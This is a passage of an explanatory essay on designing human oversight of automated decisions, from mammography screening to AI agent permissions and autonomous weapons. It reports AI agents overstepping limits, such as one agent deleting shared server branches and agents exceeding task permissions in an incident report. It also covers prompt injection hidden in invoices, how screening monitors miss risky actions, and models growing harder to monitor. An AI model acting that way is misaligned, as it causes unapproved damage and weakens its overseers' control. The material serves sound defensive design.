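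People also trust the absence of an alarm more when a system raises fewer of them. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten experienced British screening readers examine 60 mammograms, first without AI and six weeks later with software that marked suspicious areas. For the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. They also looked at these images slightly less intensively. On normal mammograms that the software wrongly marked, however, readers gave a correct all-clear more often with the software (39%) than without it (21%).

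The British test doesn't show that such marks do harm overall, because the researchers had filled it with the software's mistakes. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers distinguished cancers from normal images better with AI marks than without them. But the British result does show a drawback of raising an alarm threshold, because people also give less attention to the cases the software no longer marks.

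Adding marks can also slow reading. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reading time in the British study was 25 seconds for images without marks and 34 seconds for images with four or more. The researchers want vendors to reduce missed cancers without adding marks, but lowering a given model's threshold usually reduces missed cancers and adds marks. One compromise is to have people read the whole image before any marks appear. This limits the influence of missing marks, but again adds the time needed to judge first.

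### Testing a design

Few of these results transfer reliably to another workplace, so an organisation should test its own screen before adopting it. Suppose three caseworkers at the benefits office each review 20 software-prepared refusals a day. The office wants to compare a screen that shows the proposed refusal immediately with one that asks for the caseworker's provisional answer first. Each caseworker could alternate between the two screens weekly, with the starting screen chosen at random.

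As in an audit of legally required review, the office should plant realistic errors, such as a misread digit on a payslip, a summary that leaves out the claimant's letter, or a well-written reason based on a rule that doesn't apply. Some should come with high stated confidence. One planted error per caseworker per day keeps them rare and takes about 21 minutes per error.

Distinguishing a 40% catch rate from a 60% one takes about 95 planted errors for each screen. At three a day across both screens, the test would last 63 working days, or about three months. Unlike an hour in a laboratory, that is also long enough for habits to form. With only three caseworkers, the result would mostly reflect those three people, so a larger office should add more staff to the test before making it longer.

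The measurements should separate four outcomes, as Mishra and colleagues did: right advice accepted, right advice rejected, wrong advice accepted and wrong advice rejected. The auditor's other checks, such as blind re-decisions and logs of opened documents, are also useful here. The office can ask staff which screen they prefer, but it shouldn't choose one on that basis alone.

The office should decide beforehand how to weigh the results. Suppose three of the 60 daily refusals are wrong, and the screen that asks for a judgment first raises the catch rate from 40% to 60%. That saves three claimants a week from a wrongful refusal. If the screen also leads caseworkers to overturn one more in every hundred correct refusals, the office wrongly grants about three more claims a week. The two screens then result in about the same number of errors. An office that considers a missed rent payment worse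 than an overpayment it may later recover should choose the screen that asks for a judgment first.

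## Setting permissions for AI agents

A caseworker at the benefits office reviews one proposed refusal at a time, but an AI agent may take hundreds of actions in an hour, and each one can affect the next. Whoever sets up the agent has to decide which actions it can take alone, which need a person's approval and which are blocked.

### A budget for attention

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 100 minutes for every hour the agent works. If only 5% of the actions cannot be undone and the person reviews only those, the 15 reviews take five minutes.

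That estimate is optimistic. Twenty seconds may be enough to read a command but not to compare a payment with a contract. At two minutes each, the 15 reviews would take half an hour. A person or program also has to pick out the 5% that need review. If it misses one irreversible action in ten, one or two go through unreviewed every hour.

Small error rates also add up. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, and the mistakes are independent, an agent that takes 300 actions in an hour has a 26% chance of making at least one. People who review only the irreversible actions let most of these mistakes through, on the assumption that somebody can repair them later.

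AI agents may rarely take actions that can't be undone, such as emailing a customer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its Claude models, found that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions appeared irreversible. Claude itself classified the actions, and nearly half came from software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. The share would be higher for an agent that pays bills.

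### Levels defined by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale based on what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
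| 4 | Approver | Signs off on consequential actions and supplies things like passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can only shut the agent off |

The paper illustrates the levels with a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks only for confirmation.

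Like the levels of driving automation, these levels describe roles rather than quality. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on simple tasks. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the scale and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

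In Feng and colleagues' scale, the "consultant" is the person, but other scales use the same words differently. One that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares with theirs describes the AI's role, so its "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it.

They also propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates with a given model, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing any of these. To find the level, testers would run the agent without help and then add human involvement until it succeeded often enough. But this test partly measures ability, because if two agents never ask for anything, the one that fails more often would need more help to pass and could get a lower level.

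A single permission level for all of an agent's actions is too coarse for most workplaces. A company may want an agent to file documents without asking but never to move money without approval, so it needs a setting for each kind of action.

### Six permission settings

| Setting | What it stops | What it misses | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Whatever the reviewer recognises as wrong | Dangers that a hurried reviewer clicks through | A few serious actions |
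| Approve a plan | A wrong approach, before work starts | Departures from the plan and details it leaves out | Long tasks that could go several ways |
| Allow listed actions | Everything not on the list | Harmful uses of a listed action | Routine work in narrow steps |
| Restricted environment | Damage outside the environment | Bad work inside it, and leaks through any open connection | Experiments and unfamiliar files |
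| Screening by a second model | Actions it classifies as dangerous or unauthorised | Cases where it misjudges what the user wanted | Long tasks with too many actions for a person |
| Review afterwards | Repetition of a mistake | Harm that nobody can undo | Drafts, and files with saved earlier versions |

The best data on asking users to approve each action come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early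 in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, a pattern that resembles alert fatigue.

A screening model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. People blocked only six of the 116 it let through, so requiring both checks would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption. But the gap between people and the model is so large that these factors probably explain only part of it.

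People seem to examine plans more closely than individual permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some may prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they notice dangers. A plan can also be too vague to be a useful safeguard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a program. The agent tried to delete copies on a shared server. A plan should therefore list what the agent will delete.

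Lists of allowed actions give little protection when people write them too broadly. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and that another 43% had rules such as allowing any Python program. The second kind is hardly narrower, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A rule that allows one named program for tidying up code is much safer.

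A restricted environment, or sandbox, limits the damage from an agent's mistake even if nobody notices it. A sandbox takes work to maintain because somebody has to configure each new ability, and an agent that needs the internet cannot be fully isolated. Anthropic's launch note, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended isolated environments even for users who had turned on screening.

Claude Code's screening skips actions that only read files and, generally, edits within the project. For other actions, a model makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then looks more carefully at whatever it flagged. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user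 has to step in.

In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick step flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the careful step cut this to 0.4%, or about one an hour for an agent that takes 300 actions an hour. Together, the two steps missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

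The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with screening. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The experiment with planted commands is therefore stronger evidence.

### What users do as they gain experience

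Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action (human in the loop) to watching and stepping in when necessary (human on the loop). The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The increase may also arise because experienced users attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, or because people who dislike giving up control stop using the product before their 750th session.

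Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were clearly paying some attention, but they might still be unable to stop a deletion that takes less than a second. Some turns are also too long to watch. The typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Bainbridge reported that vigilance fails after half an hour.

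People were also less involved in complex work. For agents that other companies had built on Claude, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Both figures are probably too high, because the model used to classify the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't.

Many users eventually turn the prompts off. By mid-2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, so the strictest setting was protecting fewer people than its designers intended. In August 2026 Anthropic made screening the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

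Anthropic argues that lawmakers should not require human approval of every action an AI agent takes, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its data support that claim but are much weaker evidence against requiring approval for a few irreversible actions, since a reviewer who sees five requests a day has time to examine each one.

### Sorting actions by what could go wrong

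A company can sort an agent's possible actions by asking four questions:

- **Reversibility:** Could somebody restore the earlier state completely, and would they notice the mistake in time?
- **Reach:** How many records, people or later actions would it affect?
- **Cost:** How expensive is the worst plausible mistake?
- **Third parties:** Would it affect people who have no say over the agent?

An agent can act alone when the action is easy to undo, small in reach, cheap and internal. A person can check a sample of these actions later. A person should approve an action first if nobody can undo it and it is also costly, far-reaching or harmful to outsiders. Actions in between need a limit, a delay or a screening model. The agent should not be able to change its own permissions or delete its own logs, because either could defeat all the other safeguards.

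People setting an AI agent's permissions should give more weight to an action's worst possible outcome than to its average one. A payment reminder costs almost nothing to send, but an agent that sends 4,000 of them to customers who have already paid could do lasting damage to a business.

A delay can move some actions to a safer group by making them reversible. If payments don't leave the account until the next morning, a mistake made at noon can be reversed for the rest of the day. Keeping deleted files in a folder for 30 days has the same effect.

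### An agent that pays invoices

Imagine a wholesaler whose agent handles 150 supplier invoices in an eight-hour day. At 16 actions for each invoice, it takes 2,400 actions, or 300 an hour. The company could sort them like this:

| Action | Main concern | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice, match it to an order and enter it in the accounts | A clerk can correct errors | Agent acts alone; a person checks ten invoices a day |
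| Ask a supplier for a missing order number | Nobody can unsend an email, but little can go wrong | Fixed wording, one supplier at a time |
| Pay a matched invoice of up to €5,000 to a known account | Money may be hard to recover | Payment waits overnight, with a daily limit for each supplier |
| Pay a larger or unmatched invoice | A mistake is expensive | Person approves |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment could go to a thief | Person phones the supplier on a number already on file |
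| Raise a payment limit or delete a log | Other safeguards stop working | Agent has no access |

The daily limit matters because an agent could otherwise pay a €20,000 bill in four parts without anyone approving it.

Suppose that each day 12 payments need approval at five minutes each, three changes of bank details take ten minutes each, and the ten sampled invoices take half an hour in total. These checks take two hours a day. Reviewing every action for 20 seconds would take more than 13 hours and leave much less time for the payments that matter. The approval screen should show the invoice, the order and the account number together, not just "Pay €18,400?"

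Invoices also come from outsiders, who can hide instructions to the agent in the text. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 such attacks failed against each of three Claude models with screening on, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode. OpenAI has since updated that mode. The tests used 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, so a new kind of attack could still work. The company should therefore keep the phone call for changes of bank details.

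Somebody must also be responsible for the settings. Lee and colleagues point out that the person who works with an AI system may not have chosen its level of autonomy. An accounts clerk who has to explain a misdirected payment to a supplier should at least be able to lower the agent's limits and stop it.

### Rules written into the model

No list covers every situation, so developers also publish rules for how a model should behave when it is unsure. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, and released the current version in January 2026. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but should not check in "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks". It should also not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks for them.

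The document also states that Claude should ideally raise concerns before starting a task, because a half-finished job can do more harm than a finished one or none at all. If the invoice agent doubts a batch of payments, for example, it should ask before paying the first supplier. If it considers departing from its instructions, it should choose the most cautious option, such as raising the concern or declining to continue, rather than take drastic action on its own.

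OpenAI (2025) sets similar rules in the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec. The model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, ask questions where appropriate, and limit side effects. OpenAI also expects it to fill in missing details itself during agent tasks. Neither company gives a threshold for when a detail is important enough to ask about, so that decision depends largely on the model's judgment.

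Some evidence suggests that Claude asks when it should. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. When it stops, 35% of the time it is to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% of the time it is to get approval before acting. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

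Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) object in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that companies write such rules themselves, often with little openness or public input. They suggest using law as a minimum standard, so that an agent would follow the rules that apply to a person doing the same work. This would give the rules more legitimacy and clearly forbid an invoice agent from deceiving a supplier. It would help less with everyday questions, such as whether to ask about a €40 discrepancy, because the law generally leaves these to the company.

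Training doesn't guarantee that a model follows its rules, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a 2026 incident, one of several in the field, in which agents went beyond what their task permitted. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the same institute find that newer models are becoming harder to monitor. The wholesaler should therefore have its bank enforce the payment limits, so that a payment above them fails even if both the agent and the screening model make a mistake.

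## Revising the arrangement as machines improve

The wholesaler's payment limits suit its current AI agent and staff. A better model, a competitor with lower costs or the retirement of the last clerk who can match invoices by hand could each give it a reason to change the limits. Such causes have kept changing the division of work between people and machines since the Fitts list, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

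### Machines improve faster than rules

In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, a newer model with web access raised the machine's accuracy by 13 percentage points between 2024 and August 2026. The estimated gain from sending uncertain statements to people fell from 1.6 percentage points to 0.3. A company that hired fact-checkers in 2024 for that gain would have lost most of it within about two years.

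The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the act's oversight duties for hiring software will not apply until December 2027. One task and one law don't prove a general rule, and some rule-makers act faster. ICAO changed its collision-warning procedures 16 months after the Überlingen accident, but it was correcting a known fault in a stable technology. That is easier than writing rules for a model that its developer will replace next year.

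### Cost is a better-documented pressure than competition

Nevada's employment department planned to use AI to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits "from three hours to five minutes", according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025). The tool would read the hearing transcript and the documents, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. At least one human referee would review the recommendation and sign the decision.

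An hour of speech is roughly 9,000 words, which take over half an hour to read. A referee who finishes in five minutes therefore can't have read the full transcript of an hour-long hearing. Disagreeing with the document would also take more work than agreeing, because the referee would have to revise it and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. The plan would keep a referee in the procedure but remove most of the referee's work. Nevada's department has no competitors, so a backlog and a budget can evidently create pressure to reduce human review even without competition.

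It is harder to find evidence that firms that remove people first outperform those that don't. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) offers a theory that firms invest too little in workplaces that make good use of human judgment because some of the benefit goes to others, for example when a trained worker leaves for another employer. The paper also uses a survey of 6,799 Colombian manufacturers in which better-managed firms tended to innovate more, but that doesn't test what happens to a firm that keeps its reviewers.

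Competition may well reward removing people, but a serious accident or a firm regulator can keep them in place or bring them back. Uber went back to two people in each test car after the death in Tempe, and European regulators have so far refused to let airlines fly with one pilot at the controls while the other sleeps.

### Fewer beginners

Today's reviewers learned by doing the work that machines now do. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported from American payroll records that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% in relative terms since late 2022. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly.

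The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but interest rates had also risen, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. The researchers adjusted for shocks that hit whole firms, which addresses only part of this objection. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in Danish records up to 2024. Their result is an average for workers in exposed occupations in Denmark, so it doesn't rule out a problem for beginners elsewhere.

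Beginners who are hired may also learn less if they use AI. In a January 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test immediately afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The experiment covered only one short task, so it didn't measure learning over a career. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code, which suggests the loss is partly avoidable.

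A shortage of this kind would appear late. An office with 40 caseworkers who each stay for 20 years needs two recruits a year. If it stops hiring, it still has 30 experienced caseworkers after five years and may notice nothing wrong. But it can't quickly replace the caseworkers it has lost if the work takes years to learn and other offices have stopped training people too. The Polish colonoscopy study raised a separate worry, that experienced staff may also lose skill.

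### A better decision or a human one

If a machine became more accurate than any person at a task, some people would still want a person to do it. They and those who would hand the task to the machine disagree about the purpose of the decision.

The argument for giving a decision to whoever makes fewer mistakes, human or machine, has three premises: people affected by a decision are mainly owed a correct one, machines can make fewer mistakes than people at some tasks, and whatever else a human decision offers is either unreliable or available in some other way.

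Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) gives the fullest version. Huq limits the claim about accuracy to frequent decisions with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare, hiring and bail. Insisting on human decisions in these areas can lead to worse results. In 2018, residents pressured Flint, Michigan, into giving up a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, and the people who took over its choices found far fewer.

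Huq then considers other benefits a human decision might offer, such as participation, reasons and dignity. Defendants mostly act through lawyers, and the law protects the choice of lawyer more than participation for its own sake. Officials often give no reasons either. A quick assessment by a powerful stranger can be more humiliating than a machine's. An individual right to a human decision would also do little to correct the imbalance of power between a person and a government or large company. Huq concludes that people should instead have a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", one that respects due process, privacy and equality.

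The law professor Cary Coglianese agrees in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. He thinks people may one day demand that machines make decisions, especially where humans take years to make them.

The premise about accuracy is weaker where the machine only advises. *Man and machine* (2026), a study of AI in the courts, points out that a tool can outperform judges without improving their decisions, as happened with the radiologists reading chest X-rays.

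Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, objects that the first premise assumes somebody knows what a better decision is. Even if a self-driving car could predict exactly whom each manoeuvre would injure, its designers might still be unsure which manoeuvre it should choose. Whoever automates the choice must set a rule or goal in advance that will govern thousands of cases, whereas a judge can decide one case and leave the next open. Cox calls this difference the "scope of choice". A broad scope can suit driving, because a car that avoids more crashes also faces fewer dilemmas, while a narrow one may suit courts, where a new case can reveal that nobody had thought the principle through.

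Cox also rejects the popular argument for human judges that they can explain their decisions. A judge who responds rationally to uncertainty about which principle is right will often write an opinion that doesn't fully match how they reached the decision.

The argument for an accountable person is that some decisions, most clearly punishment, blame somebody on behalf of a community as well as sorting people into groups. Blame has to come from someone who can answer for it, which a machine cannot do, so a person must decide even if the person errs more. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, quoted in Jotwell, add that those who exercise judgment "should be vulnerable, reciprocally, to its processes and effects". A judge, unlike a program, can be tried and imprisoned. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue more generally that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations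 that algorithms can't yet handle, and that relying on what can be counted changes the nature of the decision.

The two sides are closer on punishment than they first appear. Huq borrows an example from philosophy about a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. When the owner is out, they can reasonably bet that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past sees that it is blue, and would have believed something else if it had been another colour. Statistical evidence is like the owner's bet, and can be good enough for a prediction. But punishing people based on it deters nobody, because the evidence doesn't depend on what they did. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest rather than the individual's, and that governments mostly use machines to predict. But Huq also thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component.

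The remaining disagreement is about why to keep a human judge. Huq's limit is technical, so it would lapse if machines became good at moral reasoning. Someone who thinks that blame requires an accountable person would still keep the judge. This difference hardly mattered in practice in 2020, but it matters more now that language models can discuss the ethics of a case at length.

Defenders of accountability should state how much harm they would accept to preserve it. If judges imposed 20 more unjustly long sentences per 1,000 than software would, 20 people would serve extra time so that everyone could have a human judge. A human name on the order isn't enough to justify that, because a judge who adopts the software's answer every time hasn't made the judgment that these defenders value.

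A court could recover some of the lost accuracy by having the judge choose a sentence first and then having software flag it if it is much harsher than those in similar cases. The judge would have to give a reason for keeping a flagged sentence. This leaves the blame with a person, though the court would have to test whether judges take the flags seriously.

The comparison cases would also need to change with the law. Crootof (2019), in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, warns that bringing AI into adjudication could entrench existing outcomes. Huq accepts that machine decisions may slow the development of new rules but thinks other institutions could update the law.

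### Who sets the terms for weapons

The same dispute has higher stakes when a machine can kill. Supporters of autonomous weapons can argue, as the United States did at UN talks in 2018, that a more accurate system would spare civilians. Opponents answer that a person should be responsible for each decision to kill. Huq adds a practical reason to keep a person involved: full automation makes it easier to use force. If human involvement reduced the number of drone strikes without seriously harming a war effort, there might be an obligation to keep it, even if the operators were no more accurate than the machine.

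The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some supervised defensive systems. The word "appropriate" lets the military adapt the rule to a missile defence that must react in seconds, but it also lets the military decide how much judgment is enough.

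An international treaty could limit that discretion. Parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to discuss what could form the basis of a future instrument (Travers, 2026, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, written beforehand). Most wanted binding rules, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*).

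The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status are undecided. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The wording allows a binding protocol, but the same governments can delay one.

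Without a treaty, a supplier may try to set limits by contract. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon held that it should be able to use the technology for any lawful purpose, and that a private company should not decide what the military may do. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

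Two courts have since ruled differently on two versions of the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

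A developer usually knows more than its customer about where a model fails, but nobody elected it, and it can change its terms when its interests change. A government has democratic authority, but "any lawful purpose" offers little protection where the law does not yet address what the technology can do. The litigation concerns how the government may treat a supplier, so it can't settle how much human judgment a weapon needs. If a buyer can switch to a supplier with fewer conditions, contractual limits will last only if legislators write them into law.

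### Many small handovers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future without any single handover being a mistake. The argument runs in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them in line openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because these systems need human work and thought.
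3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a company that gains economic power can use it to change the rules.
6. If they all drift in the same direction, people may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, possibly even to secure their own survival.

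People could gradually be disempowered without any machine seeking power, so 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* distinguishes this risk from that of AI systems turning against people.

The second step is the most original. An official who finds an order cruel can refuse it, leak it or carry it out slowly, and a government that needs thousands of officials has to take this into account. Software that decides benefit claims removes that check even if every decision is correct, so the office's error rate would not reveal the loss.

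Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument treats technology as the main actor. In that argument, every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, but people have historically put up more resistance than that. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people can choose whether to go through.

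People have already refused some uses of automation. Dockworkers have kept their ban on fully automated terminals, California has restricted automated dismissals, and Flint's residents got rid of an algorithm. But strikes work because ports stop without their workers, so they become weaker as ports need fewer workers. Votes don't depend on labour, which makes elections the more durable check. Resistance can also bring back worse decisions, as it did in Flint.

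Another objection is that one institution can correct another, as when a government regulates companies that have stopped serving the public. Kulveit and colleagues answer with their fifth step, that the companies can influence the government, but this shows only that the correction may fail. The last step is the weakest because it requires the drift to continue across many countries and institutions until nobody can reverse it, and no existing evidence comes close to showing that. In Jedlička's alternative, fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe social conflict before the technology arrives.

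The earlier steps are plausible enough to justify keeping count of the human roles removed. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure human influence, as well as limits on AI's influence and stronger democratic processes. An organisation could publish a list of the roles it has removed and say who can still reverse the decisions. A regulator could then assess the combined effect of changes that each looked harmless to the people who made them.

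### A procedure for changing a human role

An organisation should start by writing down why it has a person in each role, because the reason determines what evidence could justify removing that person. Greater machine accuracy can justify removing someone who is there to catch errors, but not removing a judge from decisions about punishment if the judge is there to be accountable.

An imaginary breast-screening programme examines 100,000 women a year, or 400 on each of 250 working days. Two radiologists read every mammogram. Its managers want to drop the second reading for the 60% of examinations that software tags as low-risk, which would save 240 of the 800 readings a day.

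| Step | What the programme decides in advance |
|---|---|
| Reason for the role | The second reader finds cancers that the first one misses |
| Evidence that would end it | In low-risk examinations, the second reader alone finds fewer than three cancers per 10,000, even at the upper end of the 95% interval |
| Evidence that would restore it | The software tags more known cancers as low-risk, or a clinic's share of low-risk tags jumps |
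| Staged trial | Hidden tags first, then random assignment, then wider use |
| Incident reports | Staff report missed cancers and odd tags to the programme, which alerts the vendor and other users |
| Review date | After 12 months or at a major software update; the second reading returns unless a named doctor renews the change |
| Fallback | One day each quarter without the software |

In the first stage, the software tags examinations for six months without showing anyone the tags, and both radiologists read everything as before. It tags about 30,000 examinations as low-risk. Suppose the second reader finds three cancers among these that the first reader missed, or one per 10,000. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 10,000, so the programme narrowly meets its condition. With four cancers, the upper end would be 3.4, and the second reader would stay.

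The limit of three is a judgment about how many missed cancers the saved time is worth, like the break-even point for any review. Doctors and patients should agree on it before they see the results, when nobody knows which answer the limit will produce.

The second stage randomly assigns low-risk examinations to one reader or two, because hidden tags can't show how the first reader behaves when no colleague will check the image. It then compares how often cancers appear between screenings in the two groups. One programme is too small for this comparison. Even MASAI could not rule out a modest increase in these cancers, so several programmes should pool their results.

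After that, the software could become much worse before a random sample like the benefits office's revealed it. A second reading of 5% of low-risk examinations covers 3,000 a year, and at one cancer per 10,000 it would find about one every three years. A faster check is to run 200 old mammograms with known cancers through every new version. If the old version tagged ten of them as low-risk and the new one tags 20, the second reading should return at once. It should also return if the share of examinations tagged low-risk at one clinic jumps from 60% to 75%, and continue until someone has found the cause, which might be a new X-ray machine.

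Second readings may also have served purposes that nobody wrote down, such as training junior radiologists. Juniors who no longer do them need another way to learn, such as reading old cases and then comparing their answers with what happened to the patients.

The fallback also depends on the programme still having radiologists with the time and practice to do the extra readings. At the 39 seconds per normal examination measured in Germany, restoring 240 readings a day takes a little over two and a half hours. The quarterly day without software should come without notice, to test whether the staff can do this. If they can't finish that day's images on time, the programme should add readers before it removes any more second readings.
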